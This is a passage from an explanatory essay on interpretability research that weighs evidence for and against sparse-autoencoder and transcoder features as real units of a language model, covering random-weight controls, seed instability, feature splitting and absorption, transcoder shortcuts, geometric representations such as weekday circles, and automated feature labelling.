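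The steering applied only to the prompt tokens, so the features could not directly promote words like "pathogen" at each new token of the answer. The steering seems instead to have changed how the model represented the request, which led it to refuse. A reader noted in a comment on the write-up that models can make up a justification after they have started to refuse, so the wording of a refusal is weak evidence about its cause. This objection does not apply to the gradients or the comparison with random features.

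The Gemma researchers inserted a topic that was absent, at a strength that occurs in ordinary text, and the answer changed to fit it. In the cleaning study, Lindsey and colleagues only removed a danger signal that was already present. The insertion does not show that Gemma uses the same features when it refuses a request that really is about a pathogen.

The study is also small. The researchers chose layer 5 arbitrarily and wrote all three prompts themselves. Some of the features may also not be abstract in the sense used here. The disease feature's automatic label describes words related to infectious diseases and their surveillance, and one of the top features for the hug is labelled as forms of the verb "pursue". Several of these layer 5 features could be input features for groups of related words. Later layers would then have to combine them before the model represents anything like a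 dangerous request.

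## The view that features are products of the extraction method

An SAE divides activations into as many features as its dictionary has room for, whatever vectors researchers train it on. A person or a language model then looks for a theme in the passages that activate each feature, and usually finds one. Sceptics argue that this procedure would produce plausible features even if the model contained no such units.

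People who hold this view can accept that Claude 3.5 Haiku somehow represents the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia, since ablating the danger group changed its answer. Their claim is about how the activations are divided into units. Another dictionary might have divided the same activations differently, and perhaps nothing in the model makes one division the right one.

### Features from models with random weights

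If features reflect what a model has learned, a model that has learned nothing should have few that are worth labelling. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on several kinds of random copy. One kind replaced the values in each weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. Another kept the trained token vectors and randomised the rest, and a third was the model before its first training step.

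A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote a label for each feature. It was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged from the label alone whether those tokens had activated the feature. For Pythia 6.9B, the scores on this task for the trained and random versions overlapped. In the smallest models, the random versions scored relatively low, and the gap was narrower in larger models.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that gave each occurrence of a token, such as "bleach", a new random vector. The scores fell almost to chance. The labelling procedure therefore can't produce meaningful labels for just any data, and the random models must contain some real regularity.

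The regularity probably comes from the text. A random network is still a fixed function, so "bleach" always enters it as the same vector and comes out in a similar form. Any particular word is also rare, which makes the input sparse. Suppose that an input is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz + \text{noise}$, where most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z + W\,\text{noise}$$

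which is the same sparse combination along different directions. This argument doesn't cover the thresholds in an MLP, but in toy experiments a random two-layer network seemed to keep the sparse structure and possibly add to it. Heap and colleagues leave open which effect matters more.

An SAE trained on a Pythia model with random weights can thus find a feature for the word "bleach". The label is easy to write and predicts the feature's activity well, so it gets a high score. But the score doesn't measure whether the feature is more than an input feature.

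As a rough measure of abstractness, Heap and colleagues propose the entropy of a feature's activity over tokens. They take the passages on which the feature is most active and calculate the share $p_t$ of its total activity that falls on each token $t$:

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

A feature active only on "bleach" has an entropy of 0, and one whose activity is spread equally over "bleach", "ammonia", "vinegar" and "chlorine" has an entropy of $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Entropy rose with depth in the trained models. It was generally lower in the random models and did not rise, so the trained models had something in their later layers that the random ones lacked.

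Entropy is a crude measure, though. It was high throughout in the control, where features respond to no particular token, so noise can also produce a high value. A feature for the danger of mixing chemicals could get a low value because it is active almost entirely at the word "ammonia", even though it depends on "bleach" having come earlier.

I think the random-weight result is strong evidence that a high average labelling score doesn't show that an SAE has found learned features. It is weak evidence against the features themselves. Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that SAEs miss what training adds, and they cite comparisons that did distinguish trained from random models, including one by Bricken and colleagues on one-layer transformers and another on models of chess games. Some individual features are also hard to explain as products of the extraction method. For example,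 one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was active on the name "bar" only when the code defined it as addition, and random weights would be unlikely to produce a feature like that.

### Dictionaries with random directions

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised parts of the SAE and left the model unchanged. They began with artificial data built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Each SAE had exactly 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity.

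When all the directions were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them matched 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, the TopK SAE, keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token and drops the rest. It recovered 99.9% of the directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, as is likely in language, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs recovered 7–9%, almost all among the most frequent.

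This is especially worrying for abstract features, many of which are presumably rare. Templeton and colleagues likewise found that rare concepts often have no feature of their own. But missing a rare feature is a different fault from producing a spurious one, and the result by itself doesn't show how often an SAE's features are spurious.

The researchers then compared normal SAEs with three constrained versions at layer 12 of the 26 in Gemma 2 2B. A frozen decoder has random feature directions that training can't change. A frozen encoder has fixed random weights used to determine when each feature is active, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. Training can change the directions in a soft-frozen decoder, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

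| SAE (BatchTopK design) | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

For the editing test, the researchers copy some feature values from one city name to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If the edit works, the model places Paris in Japan but still writes that its people speak French. Labels for the soft-frozen features scored almost as well as labels for normal features, at 0.88 against 0.90. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

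These numbers make SAEs look worse than they are. The editing score is the average of how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score 0.5. The frozen decoder's gain over that baseline is only about a quarter of the trained SAE's. At layer 19, the trained SAE scores 0.51 and the handicapped ones score between 0.49 and 0.51, so we can learn little about any of them from the test at that layer.

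The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. A direction can satisfy the constraint by combining 0.8 of its random start with 0.6 of a true feature at right angles to that start. Its cosine similarity with the true feature is then 0.6, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02, so the constraint leaves a lot of room for learning. Tightening the limit to 0.95 still allows a component of 0.31, which is far above chance, and the editing score fell only to 0.68.

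The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, which covered several models, layers and designs. They were significantly better at detecting concepts in 21 of them and at causal editing in 20. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than a verdict on SAEs. They did not test transcoders, so the results don't apply directly to the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

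### Different seeds, different features

If features are units of the model, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find mostly the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in the random seed used to initialize their weights. They paired the features of two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average cosine similarity, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

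Two SAEs trained on one MLP of Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, SAEs with about 131,000 features each shared only 30%.

A defender of features could reply that a model has far more features than a dictionary can hold, so each run picks up a different selection. This probably explains some of the disagreement, but the simplest version, in which every run draws at random from a common pool, doesn't fit the data. If each run had a 42% chance of including any given feature, about 1% of one run's features ($0.58^8$) would be missing from the other eight runs. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35% of features appeared in only one of nine runs. Larger dictionaries should also overlap more if they sample the same pool, but they overlapped less.

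There seems to be a stable core of features and a large group that depends on the random seed. Features found in more runs had better labels on average, and the rarest features were mostly unshared. But some unshared features also had good labels. One, with a labelling score of 0.87, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The closest feature in the other dictionary responded to single characters inside longer words. A feature for mixing cleaning products could likewise be missing from a dictionary trained with a different seed, even if the model's behaviour depended on it.

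Agreement also depends on the training method. SAEs with the older L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies had found over 90% agreement for small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2. Longer training also increased agreement. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained two SAEs together while forcing them to align. Paulo and Belrose cite this as an improvement on ordinary TopK training.

Consistency can be misleading, however, because methods with the same bias can produce the same wrong answer. Google trained all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, its public collection for the Gemma 2 models, with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose suspect that the shared seed explains some of the agreement other researchers found between features in neighbouring layers.

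How much improved training can help depends on why the runs disagree. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the SAE's loss, which has many local minima (solutions that no small adjustment improves). Better optimisation could in principle escape them. But *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) also reviews theoretical work on non-identifiability, where the data do not single out one dictionary. In that case, more careful training on the same loss would not be enough, and researchers would need some other reason to prefer one dictionary.

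### Splitting and absorption

Dictionary size changes the features too. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for text in base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary it split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. This is called feature splitting, and a small invented example shows how the loss produces it.

Suppose that a model stores every dangerous mixture as a general danger direction $d$ plus half of a direction $s_k$ for the particular products:

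$$x_k = d + \tfrac{1}{2}s_k$$

Let $s_1$ stand for bleach with ammonia, $s_2$ for bleach with vinegar and $s_3$ for bleach with rubbing alcohol. All the directions have length 1 and are at right angles. An SAE with only one place for the subject would learn roughly $d$, and a researcher would label the feature "dangerous mixture". A larger SAE has other options. Leaving aside the slight shrinking of strengths that an L1 penalty causes, they compare as follows for any one mixture:

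| Features in the dictionary | Strengths when active | Squared error | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General danger only | 1 | 0.25 | $\lambda$ |
| General danger and separate product features | 1 and 0.5 | 0 | $1.5\lambda$ |
| One feature for each mixture | 1.12 | 0 | $1.12\lambda$ |

Unless $\lambda$ is very large, the third dictionary has the lowest loss. The single "dangerous mixture" feature has become three features for particular products.

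In this example, we stipulated that the model has a general direction and three product directions. The dictionary with the lowest loss contains none of these four directions. A researcher who looked only at SAEs would find one general feature or three specific ones depending on the size of the dictionary, even though the model is the same. Each feature in the larger dictionary still has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the general direction $d$, but none represents $d$ alone.

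If the dictionary has room for the general feature and only one specific feature, the specific one goes to the most common mixture, bleach with ammonia. On a passage about bleach and ammonia, the specific feature reconstructs everything by itself, so the general feature can stay inactive, which reduces the penalty. The general feature still responds to the other mixtures, so its label would be "dangerous mixture", but it would miss the best-known one, a failure called absorption.

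Absorption happens in real SAEs. A feature for words that start with L may fail to respond to "lion" because a feature for that word responds instead. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured absorption and splitting in Gemma Scope with probes for the first letter of a word, each of which could use only a few SAE features. If a probe gets much better when it can use two features rather than one, the SAE has split the concept. The probe for L clearly improved, while the probe for N barely changed. Absorption was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries.

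In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) moved features between SAEs of different sizes to test whether a larger dictionary only divides up what a smaller one already has. They used SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features, and two of the Gemma Scope SAEs. Adding a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one sometimes improved the reconstruction, which means that the smaller SAE had missed something. In other cases it made the reconstruction worse, because the smaller SAE already represented the same information and now counted it twice.

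Some features in the larger SAEs resembled several features in the smaller one. Leask and colleagues attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which, as in the mixture example, is lower for one blue-square feature than for a blue feature and a square feature together. Real features seem to be combinations of this kind. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others.

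I find this the strongest part of the sceptics' case, because it follows from the loss that SAEs minimise and doesn't depend on poor training. It rules out the idea that a large enough SAE would list a model's features. It leaves room for the weaker claim that the model represents the danger of mixing chemicals and that SAEs of different sizes describe this at different levels of detail. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the dictionary size to suit the task. The supernodes in the attribution graphs also partly deal with splitting, since a person can put the features for bleach with ammonia and bleach with vinegar back into one group.

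Some training methods also target this problem. A Matryoshka SAE has dictionaries nested inside one another, and the smallest must reconstruct the activations by itself. This encourages it to keep general features, which should reduce absorption. On Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, however, the Matryoshka SAE was among the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the features.

### Features that disappear when a word is added

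Researchers often describe a passage by the set of features active on it. This suggests that adding information should add features and leave the existing ones active, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this by recording which SAE features were active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel". They built 200 series of these sentences, with up to five adjectives each. Their main results are for Gemma 3 270M, a very small model, but they found similar trends in models of up to 27 billion parameters.

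Adding adjectives to a noun typically switched off between 20% and 60% of the features active on the noun alone. The loss grew with the number of adjectives and often with depth. SAEs can avoid most of this loss when features do add up, since those trained on artificial data with that property mostly kept the original features if their dictionaries were large enough.

Bolik and colleagues doubt that absorption is the main cause, because Matryoshka SAEs showed much the same pattern. In absorption, a "yellow shovel" feature would replace the "shovel" one.

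The result is less damaging than it first looks. Because the adjective comes before the noun, attention can change the vector at the noun, and the model need not keep every part of its earlier representation there. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the model may already have used them. Around 80% of these features were close to their threshold at the noun, and few were strongly negative. The count also treats a weak feature that drops just below its threshold the same as a strong one that disappears, so a count weighted by strength would better test whether the main content had changed.

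Still, it is a problem for anyone who treats a list of active features as a list of the concepts in a passage. Bolik and colleagues also compared the sets with people's judgements of how typical an item is of its category, such as how typical a robin or a penguin is as a bird, and found essentially no correlation. The sets also did no better than the raw activations at sorting words into human categories.

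### Steps that a cross-layer transcoder can skip

Most of these criticisms concern SAEs. Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have a separate problem that directly affects middle-layer features. An early CLT feature can write to every later layer, so the CLT can produce a late result directly from the input, skipping an intermediate step that the model takes.

A hand-built network with two MLP layers and known weights makes the problem concrete. Its inputs $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are each 1 or −1, and its task is to detect whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The first layer computes

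$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, one of $e$ and $f$ is 1, and otherwise both are 0. The values $g$ and $h$ do the same for $c$ and $d$. The second layer combines the results:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This is 1 if both pairs differ and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), a faithful description has three active features: $e$ and $g$ in the first layer and $i$ in the second.

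A first-layer CLT feature that computes $\text{ReLU}(a-b+c-d-3)$ is active on this input and on none of the other 15. It can write the right values for $e$ and $g$ to the first layer and the right value for $i$ to the second. With a few more features for the other cases, the CLT reproduces every output without using the second layer. When researchers trained a CLT on the 16 possible inputs with enough pressure towards sparsity, it learned this solution and its reconstruction was perfect. Its graph would show the inputs leading directly to the answer, but in the real network, cutting the connection from the first layer to the second destroys the answer.

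The sparsity penalty encourages the shortcut because it increases only slightly when a feature that is already active also writes to another layer. The penalty depends on the length of the feature's concatenated output vectors, so adding a second vector of equal length multiplies the total length by $\sqrt{2}$ rather than 2. The tanh function makes the increase in the penalty smaller still. If the penalty for a feature with one output vector is $\lambda\tanh(2) \approx 0.96\lambda$, a second vector of the same length raises it to $\lambda\tanh(2\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.99\lambda$. A separate feature in the later layer would add another $0.96\lambda$.

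*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses per-layer transcoders, in which each feature writes only to the output of its own MLP. This makes the shortcut impossible, because something in the second layer has to produce $i$.

There are signs of the same effect in real models. A CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in all layers. The two methods also produced different explanations of how Gemma 2 2B continues the MIT licence, a standard software licence, with the word "sell". The per-layer transcoders included features for lists of present-tense verbs, which were active on 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and on none of 20 controls. The CLT had no apparent counterpart to these features, and its graph made the continuation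 look like pure memorisation.

In the online discussion of the argument, one reader objected that a single MLP layer could compute the toy function, so the missing step might not matter. The step doesn't matter if the graph only has to predict the correct outputs for the 16 inputs, but it does if the graph is meant to describe how the network works.

Another reader suggested trying inputs other than 1 and −1, where the shortcut should fail, and it does, at least in the simple version above. For $a = 1.5$, $b = -1.5$ and $c = d = 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and so $i = 1$, while every shortcut feature of this kind gives 0. The reply was that this test is useful but not conclusive, because different methods can agree on every input, as two methods of multiplication would.

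The evidence from real models is less certain than the evidence from the toy case, since nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma. The model may have memorised the licence, in which case the per-layer transcoders have added a step that the model doesn't perform. One proposed remedy is to penalise each layer's output vectors separately. One reader tried something similar on a Qwen 3 model and saw little change in how the active features were spread over the layers.

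*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its CLT keeps a fixed number of the strongest features across all layers combined, and on Qwen3-8B most of them were in the intermediate layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct. So CLTs don't always concentrate their features in the first layers. The method also improved the standard scores for how much of a graph runs through features rather than error nodes, but a shortcut made of features would also score well.

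For the cleaning request, this bias mostly makes a danger feature less likely to appear. A CLT that skipped steps would tend to connect "bleach" and "ammonia" directly to the refusal, yet the graph contained the danger group in between. The possibility of skipped steps is a better reason to distrust graphs with no abstract step, or to suspect that a CLT has placed an abstract feature earlier than the model computes it.

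## The view that abstraction lies in shared geometry rather than in single features

Two SAEs can divide the same activations into different features and still reconstruct them about equally well. This is expected on a third view, in which a model represents an abstract property through the way many activations are arranged relative to one another. For example, a model could separate dangerous mixtures from safe ones across hundreds of products without having a single direction that represents "danger". The best-studied arrangements of this kind involve much simpler concepts, such as the days of the week.

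### Circles for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that rarely apply together. Latitude and longitude vary more or less independently, so they are better described as two features than as one two-dimensional feature. Dog breeds rarely apply together, so each could be a separate feature.

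A circle is a natural candidate. If the days are numbered from $k = 0$ for Monday to $k = 6$ for Sunday, their positions are

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Sunday is then next to Monday, which is impossible on a straight line that has the days in order.

An SAE tends to cover such a circle with many features that point to different parts of it. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped SAE features by cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, they found circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century. The groups for these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 on a score for irreducibility. The researchers found few other interpretable shapes and could not tell whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

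GPT-2 has the weekday circle but got only 8 of 49 questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" right, about as many as it would by guessing. Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and both did much better on months. In these two models, Engels and colleagues moved the point on the circle from one day to another and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. In Mistral, they also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

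These models read the day from the circle, but they do not necessarily calculate by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month is six months after August. The model also represents months on a circle, but it first adds six and eight to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, as in ordinary decimal addition, rather than 12. A shape in the activations can therefore hold the input to a computation without showing how the model performs it.

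### A ring or seven spokes

If the circle represents time continuously, the points between Monday and Tuesday should also correspond to times. Engels and colleagues found some support for this, since "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced these shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but doubt that interpretation. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours, so the model represents the time of day mostly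 outside the circle.

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed little near each weekday and quickly in between. Steering at layer 28 of 32 changed the output more smoothly, probably because little computation remained before the output. Prompts that left the day uncertain, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", mostly moved the activation towards the centre of the circle rather than around it from one day to the other.

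This makes the weekday circle look more like seven ordinary features, each with a direction and a strength that falls as the model becomes less certain. Still, none of the seven directions alone encodes the order of the days. Gupta and colleagues also point out that weekdays are an easy case for this result because there are only seven of them. Colour or temperature might behave differently.

### An axis that carries over to new cases

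Another approach ignores the shape and asks whether a distinction learned on some cases applies to others. Suppose that a model represents four mixtures by two numbers each. Two possible arrangements are:

| Mixture | Dangerous? | Shared axis | Separate axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleach with water | No | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Bleach with ammonia | Yes | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Peroxide with water | No | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
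| Peroxide with vinegar | Yes | (3, 2) | (5, 0) |

A probe trained only on the two bleach mixtures learns to classify a mixture as dangerous when the second number is above 1. With the shared axis, it also classifies both peroxide mixtures correctly. With separate axes, it classifies both as harmless, so its accuracy on them is 50%, the same as chance. The average accuracy on left-out cases is called cross-condition generalisation performance.

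Like the earlier probe for bleach and ammonia, a probe trained on all four mixtures could combine the signals itself, so it would not reveal the difference. With separate axes, the first number plus twice the second is above 3.5 for the dangerous mixtures and no others.

The parallelism score measures this more directly. For each product, take the vector $v_i$ from the harmless mixture to the dangerous one. With $n$ such vectors, the score is their average cosine similarity:

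$$\text{PS} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(v_i, v_j)$$

With a shared axis, both vectors are (0, 2), so the score is 1. With separate axes, the vectors are (0, 2) and (2, 0), which are at right angles, so the score is 0. When there is no set way to pair the cases, researchers try every pairing and keep the highest score.

### A game with a hidden rule

In *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, Zeng and Wang (2026) applied both measures to a learning game. On each turn, the model gets one of four nonsense words, such as "baf", chooses left or right, and is told whether it was correct. The game has two sets of rules, and every correct answer under one is wrong under the other. The rules switch without warning every 15 to 32 turns.

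After one unexpected error, a player who has understood the game can reverse the answers for the other three words too, while one who has only memorised the answers must relearn each word. The latent context is the set of rules in force. Because it is not written in any token, a signal for it would be abstract in the sense used here.

Zeng and Wang ran the game on open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They counted inference as present in a session if the model was right more often than chance on the first new word after the error. This was true of only about 16% of sessions. To test whether the signal for the latent context carried over, they trained a classifier on two of the words and tested it on the other two:

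| Measure | Sessions without inference | Sessions with inference |
|---|---|---|
| Context, ordinary probe accuracy | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Context, accuracy on left-out words | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Context, parallelism score | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Word identity, accuracy in the other context | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The models always represented the word itself clearly, so the sessions differed mainly in how consistently the models represented the rules. This difference was largest in the last third of the layers.

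The difference was one of degree, though, because accuracy on left-out conditions just before a new word appeared was already about 90% in the sessions without inference. A model can evidently have a fairly general signal for the rules and still fail to act on it. The comparison also pools models of very different sizes. Larger models made the inference more often, and their contexts were easier to decode, so part of the gap may be due to size rather than to what happened within a session.

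Zeng and Wang provide stronger evidence by changing the geometry directly. They fine-tuned the models only to make the differences between conditions more parallel, not to predict text. The share of sessions with inference rose from 16% to 43%. The training had little effect when applied only to the early layers. However, the training signal used the true rule, response and outcome for each turn, so it also contained information about which distinctions mattered. Part of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from the parallel arrangement.

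These results are compatible with the view that features are parts of the computation. Parallel differences mean that a single direction separates the two contexts for every word, which is close to what that view calls a feature. Zeng and Wang measured the arrangement with classifiers and averages, so their results don't show whether an SAE would assign one feature to the rules. It might not, because feature splitting can replace a general direction with several specific features. A test on left-out mixtures could still find the shared direction in the activations even if no feature in the dictionary matched it.

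### Holism about meaning

Philosophically, the question is whether a feature has a meaning by itself or only through its relations to everything else. According to holism about meaning, what an expression means depends partly on its relations to other expressions. In a language model, words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, which suggests that a word's meaning might consist in its position relative to its neighbours.

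Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, argues that although an SAE can rebuild a word's activation from features, those features aren't thereby parts of the word's meaning. This argument opposes a rival view, suggested by SAE features, that "king" is a combination of features such as masculine, royal and leader. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many strips will be identical, and one strip can help to rebuild many words, but it reveals nothing about what they mean.

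Features do at least have readable labels, unlike strips of paper, so Grindrod looks at an example. In the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, four features are noticeably active on "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick* about growing grim:

| What the feature responds to | Strength, as a share of its maximum |
|---|---|
| Forms of "grow" | 45% |
| Words likely to precede "me", "myself" or "I" | 15% |
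| Words ending in "-ing" | 12% |
| Physical verbs, often involving body parts | 8% |

These describe how the word is used in the sentence, but the first feature supplies nearly all of the word's core meaning and is hardly simpler than the word itself. Grindrod connects this to an objection by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If "red" means "coloured" plus something else, that something else should also be a possible meaning, but it is hard to say what red without colour would be. Grindrod concludes that features are further meaningful units in the same network of similarities as the words, rather than ingredients of word meanings.

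The argument works fairly well against the idea that features are a basic vocabulary from which a model builds its words, and is weaker against abstract features. Grindrod calls the example cherry-picked to suit the opposing view, but it comes from a single-layer model, which has little room to build anything abstract, and at least two of the four features are input features. The danger group in Claude 3.5 Haiku represents something about a whole request and need not be part of what "ammonia" means. The model could still answer the request coherently without that group, so Fodor's problem doesn't obviously arise there.

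Grindrod also raises a problem for holism. Between any two directions there is always a third, so the network could have infinitely many members. Grindrod suggests that meanings are mostly discrete, so that nothing meaningful lies halfway between a feature for salt and one for air conditioning. The gaps between weekdays fit this suggestion well. Grindrod allows that some meanings are continuous, such as how tall someone must be to count as "tall".

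### Groups of features as an approximation

Someone who prefers to work with features can reply that a group of them can follow a curve even if no single one does. A simple calculation shows what this costs. Suppose that a model uses a whole circle, with all angles equally common, and that an SAE covers it with $n$ evenly spaced features, of which one is active at a time. The average squared error, as a share of the squared radius, is

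$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{n}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

The reconstruction error is about 18% with 4 features, 5% with 8, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32. Each doubling improves the reconstruction and makes the individual features narrower, so no number of features is a natural stopping point. In a toy experiment in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), SAEs slightly lowered their loss by covering a circle with more features.

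Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five designs of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and studied how they represent concepts such as colour, temperature and years. A manifold is, roughly, a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle. In principle, an SAE could represent each concept's curve with a few features that are always active together. The trained SAEs instead spread each curve over many overlapping features, far more than the curve has dimensions. Among the features for years, some responded to the last digit and so became active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Someone who labelled these features separately would probably not realise that they describe a single timeline.

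Bhalla and colleagues think this also explains some of the sceptics' evidence. Different training runs could cover the same curve with different features and equal accuracy, which would make SAEs look unstable even if the curve were stable. This is plausible, but they would need to show that the features that differ between runs cover the same curves.

To recover the curves, researchers must work out which features belong together. For colours, days and temperature, features from the same curve often did not point in similar directions, so cosine similarity was a poor guide. Grouping features by whether they tended to be active together, or tended not to, worked better. With this method, Bhalla and colleagues recovered several known structures and found a new one for measurement uncertainty in scientific text. They still consider the method an unreliable workaround, because many features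 respond to more than one thing.

Even a straight line can be split into two features, depending on whether the SAE allows negative strengths. The SAEs described so far don't, so a direction with "man" at one end and "woman" at the other needs two features. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, built an SAE that does allow them, and one of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

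Feature groups and curves can also be two descriptions of the same mechanism. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model represents the number of characters so far on a curve, and families of sparse features each cover part of it. Attention heads twist this curve to estimate how much room is left on the line. A list of features would show which part of the curve is active, but the twist is easier to understand as one operation on the whole curve.

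The disagreement with the first view is therefore mainly about the unit of analysis, and even that difference is limited, because Lindsey and colleagues grouped features by hand. If the danger group in the cleaning study covers a continuous range, perhaps from mild irritants to lethal gases, its features should change in a regular order as the hazard gets worse. A single label such as "danger of mixing chemicals" would hide that order. A researcher would have to vary the hazard step by step to see it, which takes much more work than reading the passages on which one feature is active.

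## Does a feature respond to meaning or to wording?

The cleaning feature's label, "danger of mixing chemicals", is someone's guess from a sample of passages. Most passages about the danger of mixing bleach and ammonia also contain those two words, so a feature for the danger and a feature for the words would be active on much the same text. If features are parts of the model's own computation, the cleaning feature should stay active when the same danger is described in other words. Sceptics expect many well-labelled features to fail this test, since even models with random weights yield features with good labels. If abstraction lies in shared geometry, the model as a whole could track the danger across wordings while each feature covers only some of them.

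### How a label is made

A person can label a feature from its passages, promoted tokens and connections, but a language model writes most labels, often using only the passages where the feature is most active. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) used GPT5-mini to label 36,864 features of SmolLM2, a small open model, from the 16 passages on which each feature was most active. The prompt marked the tokens where the feature was active and asked for a short description of what the feature captured. If a feature detects a dangerous combination, the marked token might be "ammonia" in every passage, so GPT5-mini could easily label the feature "ammonia" and miss the combination.

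A feature's label depends on which passages the labeling model sees. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 passages per feature, each 32 tokens long, and compared ways of choosing them. Labels based on the passages that activated the feature most strongly were short and specific but missed much of its weaker activity. Labels based on passages of all activation strengths covered more but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Suppose the cleaning feature is strongly active on bleach with ammonia and weakly active on any warning printed on a bottle. The model might then label it "bleach and ammonia" from the strongest examples or "household products" from a wider sample, leaving out the danger in both cases.

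Abstract features are especially hard to interpret from short passages. If a text mentions bleach 50 tokens before ammonia, a 32-token passage around "ammonia" leaves out "bleach", so a reader can't tell from the passage that the feature depends on both. Paulo and colleagues expected their method to do poorly on features that are active over longer contexts, and left these for later work.

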